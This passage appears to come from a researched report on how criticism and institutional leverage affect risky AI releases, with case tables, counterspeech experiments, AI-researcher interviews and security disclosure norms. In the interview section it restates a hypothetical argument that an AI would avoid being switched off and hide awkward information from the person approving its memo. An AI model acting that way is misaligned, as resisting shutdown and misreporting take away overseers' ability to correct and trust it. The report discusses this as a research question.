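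These counts don't show that the retractions had no effect. Some of the 2020 papers must have been under way in April 2019, and there might have been many more without a retraction. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, a 2023 follow-up, found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the Princeton count. Use may have declined, but the two studies searched in different ways, so their counts aren't really comparable.

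Researchers were still using Duke's images in 2025 and 2026. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) includes DukeMTMC-reID among its nine test sets. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) mentions that Duke retracted the data "although some works continue to use it", and then uses the data to compare methods. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports results on three Duke-derived sets, but the researchers promise, for ethical and legal reasons, not to share the related processing code or trained models.

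So some people in the field know of the norm, though many of them follow it only partly. *Instruct-ReID* (2023) followed it more closely by checking that none of its datasets had been withdrawn. It is hard for a researcher to give up a benchmark alone, because they can then no longer compare a new method with earlier ones.

Researchers throughout science also continue to cite retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that other works cited 212 of 397 retracted papers, or 53%, a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had only one such citation, though, so the Duke images have remained in unusually wide use.

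### The cases side by side

| Case | Tone of the response | Private contact before the outcome | Leverage | Outcome | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy, 2019 | Respectful from OpenAI and Shlegeris, snide from others | Long conversations | None used | Withheld his full-size model for five months | None before he published it |
| Gokaslan and Cohen, 2019 | No reply | Unanswered emails | None | Published | Public from the start |
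| Kosinski and Wang, 2017 | Hostile in public | A call months earlier, according to the critics | Journal, which went ahead | Published and continued | Paper still public |
| Kilcher, 2022 | Polite, rude and insulting | With Hugging Face before release | Hugging Face | Host blocked the files | On other sites |
| Hartford, 2023 | Hostile, according to supporters | Unknown | Employer and host | Models stayed up and he made more | Public |
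| DeepNude, 2019 | Mostly hostile | Emails with a reporter | None known | Withdrawn in about a day | Code and copies online |
| DukeMTMC, 2019 | Critical and factual | Unknown | University ethics board | Withdrawn, with a later apology | Derived datasets |
| MS-Celeb-1M, 2019 | Critical and factual | Unknown | Microsoft's management | Quietly removed within days | Original, derived datasets and models |
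| Tiny Images, 2020 | Sharp but reasoned | A reporter's alert | None used | Withdrawn with an apology | Unknown number of downloads |
| Harrisburg, 2020 | Severe but reasoned | Unknown | Springer Nature | Springer did not publish it | None known |
| Galactica, 2022 | Factual criticism and mockery | Unknown | Meta's management | Demo paused within three days | Models still available |
| Zurich, 2025 | Reasoned from moderators, severe from Reddit | Complaint to the university | University and Reddit | Team dropped the paper in about three days | Summary of results online |

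Harsh criticism probably worked with DeepNude, and it may have helped with Galactica and in Zurich. But each case also drew enormous publicity, which might have been enough without the insults. Alberto, for example, wrote about going viral and about misuse, but didn't mention anyone's tone.

Withdrawal is linked more closely to an institution's leverage than to the critics' tone. In five of the seven withdrawals at the bottom of the table, an institution could block the work or had already started to act. The exceptions are DeepNude and Tiny Images, where the critics' tone was very different. Leverage isn't always enough, since it also matters whether the institution wants to use it. A journal and an employer had some power over Kosinski and Hartford, and neither stopped them.

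The kind of fault critics identified may also matter. The Duke team had broken the terms of its approval, and the Tiny Images creators had published slurs. Both could check the facts, and neither would have defended the practice. Kilcher, Kosinski and Hartford disagreed with their critics about whether publishing was harmful at all, and a critic can't settle that by pointing to an offensive label. This would explain why Torralba apologized and Kosinski argued back when the criticism was similarly severe. But so would how much they had to lose by giving way, which was little for the owners of an old dataset and a lot for someone like Hartford, who was just getting started.

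Private contact has had mixed results. Conversations persuaded Leahy not to release his full-size model, but the advocacy groups' call with Kosinski and Wang apparently didn't work, and neither did the moderators' first complaint in Zurich. Leahy also made his decision before anyone could download the full-size model, whereas almost everyone who withdrew something after release left copies behind.

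The table can't support rates such as "seven of twelve criticised releases ended in withdrawal", since seven of the rows were included because they ended that way. Uneven news coverage also distorts the comparison between harsh and polite criticism. Suppose critics attack 500 releasers harshly and write politely to another 500, and 5% of each group withdraw. That makes 25 withdrawals in each group, so tone has no effect. If journalists report 20 of the harsh cases and two of the polite ones, because a public fight makes a better story, news reports will show ten withdrawals after harsh criticism for every one after polite criticism. Most of the 950 releasers who did not withdraw would also be missing from the news, so nobody could use it to calculate how often either approach works.

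## What do experiments show about hostile and respectful responses?

Experimenters can separate the effect of a critic's tone from everything that comes with it by randomly assigning who gets which reply, which isn't possible in the public cases. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on people about to release AI work, but psychologists and political scientists have run them with students, voters and thousands of Twitter users.

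### Reactance

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, which holds that when people believe they are free to do something and someone threatens that freedom, they feel an urge to restore it. The urge should be stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the pressure is heavier. They can restore the freedom by doing the forbidden thing, or they can become hostile to whoever applied the pressure. A programmer who hears that he has no right to publish a model might upload it partly to show that he can.

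The theory is about pressure, which is different from rudeness. A courteous letter still applies pressure if it sets a Friday deadline for deleting the files, and a rude letter can leave the decision to the reader.

An insult can also make people resist because it threatens their self-image. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, point out that giving way means admitting a mistake, and that people dislike feeling open to manipulation. They suspect that condemnation makes people harder to persuade but allow that it may still discourage the conduct it condemns. This distinction matters here because a critic who wants a model taken down doesn't need the releaser to agree.

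Reactance is also easy to confuse with the "backfire effect", in which people believe a false claim more strongly after a correction. Some researchers have found this effect in particular groups, but He, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Corrective or Backfire* that many studies have failed to replicate it. Corrections may therefore strengthen false beliefs less often than is popularly thought.

### The same complaint in different tones

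Alexander Czopp, Margo Monteith and Aimee Mark came closest to varying tone alone. In *Standing Up for a Change* (2006), they led participants to make stereotyped inferences about Black people, then had someone confront them about those inferences with more or less hostility. Participants resented the confrontation, particularly when it was hostile, and thought worse of the confronter. But they also felt bad about themselves and went on to give fewer stereotyped answers. The hostile confrontation reduced stereotyping about as much as the milder one.

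So people can dislike a critic and still do what the critic wants. This is the strongest experimental evidence against the idea that a harsh response must fail, but the participants had nothing to lose by changing their answers in a laboratory task. Their guilt also suggests that they already thought stereotyping was wrong and only needed someone to point out that they were doing it. The creators of Tiny Images were in a similar position when they learned about the slurs in their dataset, but Kilcher didn't accept that his model had harmed anyone.

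Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, tested whether polite, hedged factual corrections work better than direct ones, since earlier studies had disagreed. In their survey experiment, people who said they would share a false story saw a correction that was either direct or hedged, with a short or a detailed explanation. The style made very little difference to whether people engaged with the correction or accepted it. Hedging is only a small part of respect, though, and even the direct corrections weren't insulting.

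### Different messages to people who post abuse

Between November 2020 and January 2021, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues tested replies to 1,350 Twitter users who had just posted racist or anti-immigrant abuse (*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, 2021). About 40% were a control group and got no reply from the researchers. The others each got one public reply within a day, from one of six accounts the researchers ran. These accounts had about 100 followers each and didn't reveal the owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality.

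One reply appealed to empathy by saying that such language hurts the people it describes. Another warned users that their friends and family could see the tweet. The humorous reply was a picture of an animal getting in the way, with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting."

Users who got the empathy reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the original tweet. Over the next four weeks they also sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets and about 92 fewer tweets of any kind. The warning and the joke had no clear effect on any of the six outcomes.

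Deletion is the most relevant outcome here, because deleting a tweet is a small-scale version of withdrawing published work. The effect was 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). Its p-value was 0.009, or 0.053 after adjustment for the number of outcomes, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The fall in xenophobic tweets was smaller, at 0.10 standard deviations, and less certain. Xenophobic tweets also didn't clearly fall as a share of what people posted, so the reply may have led some users to tweet less without making them any kinder.

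This experiment doesn't isolate respect, because the messages contained different arguments. The empathy reply gave users a reason to stop, the warning appealed to their reputation, and the joke gave no reason. The joke, which is the closest thing to a dismissive response in these experiments, neither stopped people nor noticeably provoked them.

*Generative AI May Backfire for Counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested empathy and warnings in a larger experiment, with 2,664 users of the same platform, and ranked the messages differently. A standard warning about consequences reduced hateful posting. Replies that a language model had tailored to each user's post didn't help and may have made things worse. A tailored reply seems more like serious engagement than a stock sentence does, so this result is some evidence against the view that personal attention is enough. Together,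 the two experiments leave it unclear whether empathy works better than a warning.

### The same message from different people

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) sent the same message from different accounts. He found 242 white men who regularly posted offensive language on Twitter and had aimed a racist slur at another user. Except for a control group, each man received a short reply reminding him that such language hurts real people. The accounts that sent it showed a cartoon of either a white or a black man. Some accounts had no more than ten followers, and others had just over 500 followers that Munger had bought.

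Only the white account with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur. Compared with the control group, they used it 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. After two months the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The other accounts produced smaller reductions that could easily be due to chance.

The effect therefore depended on who was speaking, even when the tone and argument were the same. This is a reason to be careful about crediting politeness in Leahy's case and others like it, where the polite people were also prominent or belonged to the releaser's own field. But Munger's groups had only about 50 men each, and a few hundred purchased followers are a crude stand-in for professional standing.

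In Munger's experiment, about 30% of the men who got a reply answered it, and some of them abused the account that sent it. A few used the slur more for a short time. Munger thinks this defiance may be why the effect was less certain in the first week than over two weeks. The men's overall use of the slur still fell, so visible anger at a critic doesn't reliably predict what people do later.

The reduction came entirely from the 158 men who showed neither a real name nor their face. Among the other 84, no version of the reply reduced use of the slur, and those who heard from the black account with few followers used it more. Munger had expected identifiable users to respond better. He warns against generalising, since users had chosen how anonymous to be, and 84 men across five groups is a very small sample. But most people who release AI work use their own names, so we can't assume that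 the main result applies to them.

### Polite corrections in public

Correcting someone politely can have unwelcome effects. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) started with two opposite predictions in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*. A correction might make people pay more attention to accuracy, or it might make them defensive and distract them from accuracy.

Researchers chose 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. The researchers replied from accounts they ran, each with at least 1,000 followers, saying that the story might not be true and linking to evidence. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the quality of the news sources that users retweeted fell by about 1% over the next 24 hours. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan, and the language in those retweets became about 3% more toxic.

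The tweets people wrote themselves did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that people spend much longer on their own tweets than on retweets. He thought a public correction draws their attention away from accuracy, perhaps towards embarrassment. The effect was slightly larger when the correction came from an account of the user's own party, so hostility between the parties doesn't explain it. In Munger's experiment, by contrast, belonging to the same group as the speaker had seemed to help.

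Some people reacted badly to these public corrections even though all of them were polite. The results can't show whether rude corrections would have done better or worse, because none were tested.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), including Mosleh, followed a much larger group for longer in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. X, formerly Twitter, lets contributors write notes on misleading posts and displays a note when people who usually disagree find it helpful. Chuai and colleagues compared about 29,000 posts that received a visible note with a similar number whose proposed notes never appeared. The posts came from 19,854 accounts, which they tracked for four weeks before and after.

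After a first note, people posted about as much as before (an estimated change of −0.1%, 95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). Misleading posts rose by an estimated 3.8% (−0.7% to +8.4%), so a sizeable reduction looks unlikely, though there may have been no change.

The quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading beforehand behaved differently, posting 10.2% more after the note. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, though this increase was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Defiance might explain the pattern, but Chuai and colleagues couldn't observe whether these people had noticed the notes. The researchers also didn't assign notes at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

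Chuai and colleagues tested hostility indirectly, by measuring the moral outrage in fact-checking replies during the six hours around a note's appearance. They detected no difference in how posting changed between people who faced rising outrage and people who didn't. This is weak evidence, because certain kinds of posts tend to attract outraged replies, but it fits Czopp and colleagues' finding that hostility made little difference to behaviour.

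Chuai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people are more likely to delete a post when it carries a visible note. Public correction can therefore lead someone to withdraw a post without changing what they publish afterwards. They also cite evidence that people break fewer rules after a platform removes their post and explains why, whereas temporary bans can lead people to post more often and post worse content. Giving reasons may therefore help even when the speaker has leverage, as Hugging Face had over Kilcher.

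An observational study by He and colleagues did find an advantage for politeness. They collected 55,549 responses to Twitter users who had challenged false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Challenges that led people to reject the false claim were more often polite, and more often contained evidence, than challenges that led people to defend it. The gap was larger for evidence than for politeness. But users may have been more polite to people who seemed reasonable, and a response could come from any bystander, not just the person who had posted the claim. The responses were also only written replies, and people can agree with someone on Twitter without changing anything else they do.

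### Conversation and good listening

Kalla and Broockman ran three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters. These exchanges were closer to an hour's conversation than a single sentence from a stranger is.

In the first experiment, canvassers visited voters at home in 2018 to talk about unauthorized immigrants. In the full version, they asked for the voter's opinion and listened without criticising it. They told a story about themselves or an immigrant they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They also corrected misconceptions and made arguments. The short version was much like an ordinary political canvass, with the corrections and arguments but no exchange of stories. A comparison group had a one-minute chat about something else.

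The short version had no detectable effect. The full version moved voters' attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained about four and a half months later. Voters strongly supported 33% of pro-immigrant policies after the full conversation, compared with 29% in the comparison group. The change was small but lasted much longer than the effect of Munger's replies. Similar conversations about transgender people had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations in person and 0.04 by phone.

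These results support a respectful approach more strongly than any of the Twitter results do. They still don't separate respect from content, because the full version added both stories and non-judgmental listening. The full version also lasted about 11 minutes, compared with five for the short one. Kalla and Broockman doubt that the extra time explains the result, since longer conversations did no better in their second experiment. In that experiment, canvassers who showed a video of someone else's story were as effective as those who also exchanged stories with the voter. A follow-up, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), distinguishes several ways of using stories and finds support for letting people hear about someone else's experience. So the story may matter at least as much as the manner of the person telling it.

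In four laboratory experiments published in 2017, Guy Itzchakov, Avraham Kluger and Dotan Castro varied how well someone listened while a participant talked about an opinion. Attentive, empathic listeners who didn't judge or argue made speakers less anxious and less defensive. The speakers also became more aware of contradictions in their own views, and their attitudes became less extreme.

Similarly, Leahy valued his call with OpenAI, but it didn't change his plan. Itzchakov and colleagues measured opinions, and a person can come to see both sides of a question without acting differently.

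### What each experiment varied

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czopp and colleagues | Hostility of a confrontation | The complaint | Stereotyping fell about equally |
| Martel and colleagues | Hedging and length of explanation | The factual correction | Very little difference |
| Hangartner and colleagues | Tone and argument together | The speaker | Empathy increased deletion by 8.4 points |
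| Munger | Speaker's race and followers | Every word | One speaker had an effect, which faded within two months |
| Mosleh and colleagues | Whether a polite correction arrived | Politeness | Slightly worse retweets for a day |
| Chuai and colleagues | Whether a public note appeared | The note system | No overall change in four weeks |
| Kalla and Broockman | Stories and listening together | The arguments | Small change in attitudes over four months |
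| Itzchakov and colleagues | Quality of listening | No argument from the listener | Less extreme attitudes |

Only two teams, Czopp and colleagues and Martel and colleagues, changed the tone of a criticism while keeping its point the same, and neither found that the gentler version worked better. The good results for respect come from experiments that added something else, such as a reason or a story. A speaker may still need to be respectful to get someone to listen to a story for ten minutes, and people are unlikely to tell a hostile stranger about a time when they needed compassion.

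These experiments also provide limited evidence about hostile responses, because the replies were mostly civil apart from the confrontations Czopp and colleagues staged. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers send someone hundreds of insults or try to get him fired, so the treatment Hartford's supporters described has no experimental equivalent.

### From tweets to releases

Twitter users can delete a post in seconds and write another, but someone releasing AI work may have to give up months of work, a publication, or the credit for being first. That should make any short message much less effective. But an announced release can also attract calls from experts who have read the work closely, which is a far stronger treatment than one sentence from an account with 100 followers. Nobody knows which difference matters more.

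Even an equally large effect would make little difference when many people could publish the same work. In the earlier example of 20 capable people, persuading the one who was certain to publish lowered the chance of a release by about 14 percentage points. If a reply persuaded her only 8.4% of the time, the rate at which the empathy message led to deletion, the chance of a release would fall by about one percentage point.

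How long an effect lasts also matters differently for a model release, because a model only has to be uploaded once, so withholding it means deciding again every week not to. An effect that fades within two months, as Munger's did, would delay a release without preventing it. Leahy withheld his model for five months, and the argument he had accepted about norms probably influenced him for longer than the pleasure of a friendly call would have.

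The experiments on abuse concern people who broke a rule that most of society accepts, and those on false news concern stories that readers can check. Releasers often believe that publishing is right, and they can cite colleagues who agree. Immigration is a better comparison in this respect, because voters sincerely disagree about it. Civil arguments alone had no effect on those voters, but the canvassers had come to their doors uninvited. Someone like Leahy, who has asked for objections, is probably much easier to persuade with an argument.

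The slight decline in the quality of what people retweeted after a correction probably doesn't apply to model releases. It appeared only in quick, careless sharing, not in original tweets, and a release takes at least as much thought as an original tweet. Someone who is publicly embarrassed over a release might still write angry posts about the critics, as Kilcher did, but become more careful about the next project.

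Brehm's theory gives a reason to expect more defiance from releasers than from Twitter users, because many open-source developers care a great deal about the freedom to publish. The theory could also be tested in a way that none of these experiments tried. Critics could make the same request with equal courtesy, with some demanding that the releaser withhold the model and others saying explicitly that the decision is the releaser's to make. If reactance is the main problem, the second version should work better.

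## What do AI researchers and open-source developers say changes their conduct?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked with 97 AI researchers about whether advanced AI might be dangerous. When Gates wrote to most of them five to six months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

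These were long, polite conversations with people who publish AI research, so they are more like talking to someone about to release risky work than replying to an abusive tweet is. But Gates didn't choose people who were about to release something risky, and the interviews were about future AI systems, not publishing. The project's assistants recorded only three interviewees bringing up dual use, though they weren't looking for it systematically.

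### How the interviews ran

According to the project's *Interviews* page, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from those who submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, in 2021. The other five came from recommendations. Most of the 97 were early in their careers. The group's median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

In a LessWrong discussion, Gates said the invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI, without mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied, and thought this skewed the sample towards "friendly, sociable people" who had time and wanted to talk, help or earn some money. The study would therefore have missed people who release risky AI work and ignore emails from strangers.

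The interviews were video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what the researchers worked on, what excited and worried them about AI, and whether they thought machines would ever do every job that people do now. Then Gates presented two arguments to them.

- People find it hard to translate what they want into a mathematical goal, so a highly intelligent system may pursue something its designers didn't intend. Gates used the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects.
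- Such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. It might, for instance, leave awkward information out of a memo that a person has to approve.

For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point that it was valid. Those who disagreed often replied that developers would test such systems first, that nobody would give a machine that kind of goal, or that people would supervise it.

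Gates was less likely to go on to ask researchers who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on the problem themselves, to avoid frustrating them. This was considerate and probably kept the conversations pleasant, but it also meant that the people who disagreed most had a somewhat easier interview.

### What the follow-up can tell us

Gates emailed 86 of the 97 in July 2022, leaving out 11 who had already agreed to share their transcripts. Of the 86, 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported a new action at work. Counting the four who didn't reply as unaffected lowers these figures only slightly, to 49% and 14%. The serious gap in the data is at the invitation stage, where at least 95% of people dropped out.

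Both questions were yes-or-no, and both are vague. A new action could be anything from reading a paper to abandoning a project. A lasting effect needn't mean agreement either. Among people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of them may have come away with better objections. (The second argument showed no such pattern, so this may be chance.)

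Interviewees were also answering an email from the person who had interviewed and paid them, and who was now asking permission to publish their transcripts. Someone who had enjoyed the conversation might well say it had mattered, whether or not it had. Interviewees also had to separate the conversation's influence from that of other events in a busy few months for the field, when OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 and Google announced PaLM, a very large language model.

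People's stated plans were a poor guide to what they did. Thirteen researchers had told Gates they might be interested in working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Eleven of them later answered a question about whether they had taken any new actions, and none had. With so few people, this could easily be luck. If each had a 15% chance of reporting an action, all eleven would report none about one time in six. Still, a critic who hears "I'll certainly think about it" from a releaser shouldn't put much weight on it.

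Answers to a more direct question better matched what people reported later. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. Those 24 were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and nobody who had said no reported a new action. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so 41% is too high for the whole group.

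The results are decent evidence that a friendly conversation can influence some AI researchers, at least by their own account. They aren't evidence that friendliness works better than hostility, because none of the interviews were hostile. There was also no group that received the same arguments in writing, and none that Gates left alone. Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments did have a comparison group, and the effects were small.

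The information may have mattered more than how it was delivered. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, so many were probably hearing these arguments for the first time, and a brusque lecturer could have told them the same things. They might not have listened to such a lecturer for an hour, but we can't tell from the study.

### Who makes the argument, and about what

A related project, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested how machine learning researchers responded to essays and talks on AI safety. The materials included pieces by the AI researchers Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell, and a talk on existential risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field to more philosophical material. This fits Munger's finding that the speaker matters, but insiders also write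 differently and choose different examples, so the researchers may have been responding to the content rather than to who wrote it.

The interviewees who were open to working on alignment mostly wanted a specific problem close to their existing work. Those who weren't said that it wasn't their job, or that they would need to see the danger in current systems. People about to release risky work may also respond better to specific requests. They can act the same day on a request to wait until the maintainers have patched a flaw, but if they are asked to consider the long-term risks, they have to work out what to do.

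Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to take up safety research, held individual calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gates's 15%. Gates asked about actions people had already taken, and they hadn't known the interview would be about safety, while people who accept a call from a safety organisation are presumably already curious. Some participants also don't answer such questions. In an earlier evaluation, Arkose had 86 answers from 161 calls about how the call would change people's involvement. When Arkose was closing for lack of money, a reader of its 2025 announcement asked whether it had followed the participants' careers or publications, which would be much better evidence than their impressions.

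### What researchers think about publication

AI researchers tend to favour caution about publication when asked about it in general. In autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey on ethics and governance. A majority thought machine learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it.

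Few of Happe and Cito's cyberattack papers reported a concrete measure against misuse, so practice seems to lag well behind stated support for caution. But different people wrote the papers and voiced the support, and offensive security has its own customs, so the contrast doesn't prove hypocrisy. A researcher can also consistently want a review that applies to everyone and still publish without one, because of the competitive pressure that worried Leahy. So a critic can't infer much from general support for caution about what a particular person releasing AI work will do.

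More recent surveys have mostly asked about AI and its risks in general. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a University College London survey of AI researchers conducted in the summer of 2024, asked about their values, their hopes for the technology and the role of the public. It found that the researchers' views were more ordinary than public debate about AI suggests. It recommended that researchers and policymakers work on harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones.

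In another survey from 2025, many of the AI experts who took part knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least tended to worry least. This may mean that explaining the ideas would make people more careful, or it may mean that people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject. Gates's interviews suggest that explanation has some effect, though only on a minority and by their own report.

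A critic could conclude from these two surveys either that they should stick to present harms or that they should teach the unfamiliar arguments. Leahy's case shows that the less obvious argument can work. However, general attitudes towards AI are very different from a decision about whether to publish a finished model under one's own name.

### The deepfake developers

Developers of a tool that people were already misusing gave much more concrete answers. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of a project that makes free software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The paper cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent.

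The eleven participants were all men, mostly from the United States and Europe. Some led or moderated the project, and others wrote code for it or only used it. Widder and colleagues chose this project because it had taken a public stand against such pornography, and its leaders helped with the recruitment message. So they were probably more willing to talk about ethics than most deepfake developers.

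Much of their reasoning started from what the free software movement calls "Freedom 0", the right to run a program for any purpose. The project's licence guarantees that right and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass it on. One leader regretted that he couldn't stop people from using the program in ways he disliked, because "there are no restrictions on it." The licence does allow any use, and the project could hardly change it without the consent of many anonymous contributors, but he had helped to choose it. Widder and colleagues think the norm was so strong that he no longer saw the licence as his own decision.

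Members' other main argument was that the technology was inevitable. They pointed out that the original face-swapping program had been circulating for years and that rival tools existed, so people would use another if theirs disappeared. One leader applied this argument even to a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software. He also thought somebody else would have done his work on the software if he hadn't. Others compared the program to paint or Photoshop and said the user was responsible. Some argued that plenty of obvious fakes would teach the public not to trust video, much as Zhang had argued about GPT-2 and fake text.

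The developers had considered a number of ways to limit misuse, and they were quite selective about which ones they adopted.

| Measure | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help people make pornography, and ban those who ask | Adopted | Developers can choose whom they spend their time on |
| Publish a statement on acceptable uses | Adopted | Discourages misuse and protects the project's name |
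| Adopt a code of conduct | Adopted | GitHub, which hosted the code, required it |
| Build in a filter against nudity | Rejected | Users could remove it or switch to a copy without one |
| Mark every video as fake | Rejected | Users could remove the mark |
| Close the source code to control its use | Rejected | It would "kill the project" and end free help from volunteers |
| Stop development | Rejected | Other tools would take its place |

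The developers adopted measures that restrict what they do and rejected ones that would have restricted users or ended the project. A critic who asks such a group to stop helping abusers is appealing to a freedom the developers value, their control over their own labour. A request for a filter would probably meet more resistance, however politely it was worded, because adding one would mean taking freedom away from others.

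The leaders' case against filters was weaker than they thought. One member noted that most people who want to make abusive videos aren't interested in how the program works and "just want the end result," so a filter would stop many of them even if a good programmer could remove it. The leaders replied that users would move to a copy of the software with no moderation. That worry is reasonable, but nobody had tested it. Refusing help is also a weak safeguard. It leaves the program as capable as before, and one leader admitted that people who use it for pornography won't tell the developers. Another leader sometimes saw evidence of such use in crash reports, but he tried not to read it because the reports helped him improve the software.

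The group was happy to be accountable for the code itself. One member praised open source because anyone can inspect it, and mentioned a closed deepfake program whose author had hidden code in it to mine cryptocurrency on users' computers. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms like this, which better code can fix, from harms that occur when a program works as intended. GPT-4chan, for example, worked as its developer intended. Openness helps with the first kind of harm but may spread the second.

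### What moved the project

No study seems to have asked many AI releasers how criticism or harassment affected what they did next. The deepfake interviews are probably the closest research, and the developers in them described pressure mostly from companies. After news coverage linked the project to pornography made without consent, Google removed it from search results and GitHub put its code behind a login page. One leader said the public statements were a response to this. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions, and the project had to adopt the code of conduct before GitHub would remove the login page.

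So leverage changed how the project presented itself and moderated its forums, but the program stayed public and its developers kept making it more realistic. The platforms' treatment also left some resentment among the project's leaders, who complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website but apparently hadn't faced the same restrictions.

They also cared about their reputation, independently of the platforms. One leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone used the software for something he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. Professional deepfake artists were tired of being associated with pornography, and some had begun to call their work "synthetic media". According to one member, this association was a large part of why people in the community were "rather hostile" to newcomers who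 asked for help with pornography. They evidently thought hostility helped discourage bad conduct.

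## What happened in computer security, physics and biology?

AI developers have argued about publication mainly since 2019, but security researchers, physicists and biologists have been asking one another to hold findings back for much longer. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing computer security's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling everyone else.

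### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can publish it, sell it, report it to the software's maker (the vendor), or keep quiet. In the 1990s many finders favoured full disclosure, which meant publishing every detail at once. Their dispute with vendors was often bitter, though both sides had a point. Finders argued that vendors ignored private reports, and that customers couldn't protect themselves from a flaw they had never heard of. Vendors replied that attackers would see the details too, because they read the same mailing lists as customers.

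Most people in computer security now accept coordinated disclosure as a compromise. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) describes how it works. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or to a third party such as a government body. The vendor keeps in touch while it investigates, and the two coordinate the announcement. The finder waits for a fix only as long as the vendor responds and nobody seems to be using the flaw in attacks.

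Deadlines made that condition concrete. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between finders and vendors, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero began allowing vendors 90 days in 2014. A deadline gives the finder some leverage, because the vendor knows the flaw will be published if it stalls. A few companies have paid for bug reports since 1995, but these bounties became common only after about 2013. Legal protection came last and is still incomplete. US regulators exempted security research from part of copyright law in the 2010s, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue them.

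### The 2016 survey

In 2015, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought companies, researchers and civil society groups together to discuss these issues. A working group from these meetings surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 companies that make or run technology. Just over half of the researchers were in the United States, and the rest were in 50 other countries.

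Most of the researchers (92%) generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, while 4% typically went straight to the public and 4% typically told nobody. But more than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline for responding, and another 20% had considered it. Almost all (95%) expected to hear when the vendor had fixed the problem, but only 58% did.

| What a finder can get | In practice | Answers in the survey |
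|---|---|---|
| A reply | Updates while the vendor investigates | 70% expected this in return for a report |
| A deadline | A time by which the vendor should fix the flaw | Over 90% wanted one, but only 18% of those wanted it to be rigid |
| Credit | A public acknowledgement | 53% expected it, while 14% preferred to stay anonymous |
| Money | A bounty | 15% expected it |
| Legal protection | A promise not to sue, or an exemption in law | 60% feared legal action |

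Far more researchers expected to be kept informed than expected to be paid. The working group concluded that bounty programmes may help finders more by setting out who will answer them and what they are allowed to do than by paying them. HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that coordinated disclosure exists only because companies pay for it. The survey counts against this, since fewer than one in five of the companies with well-developed procedures offered a bounty. But people may be reluctant to say in a survey that they do it for the money.

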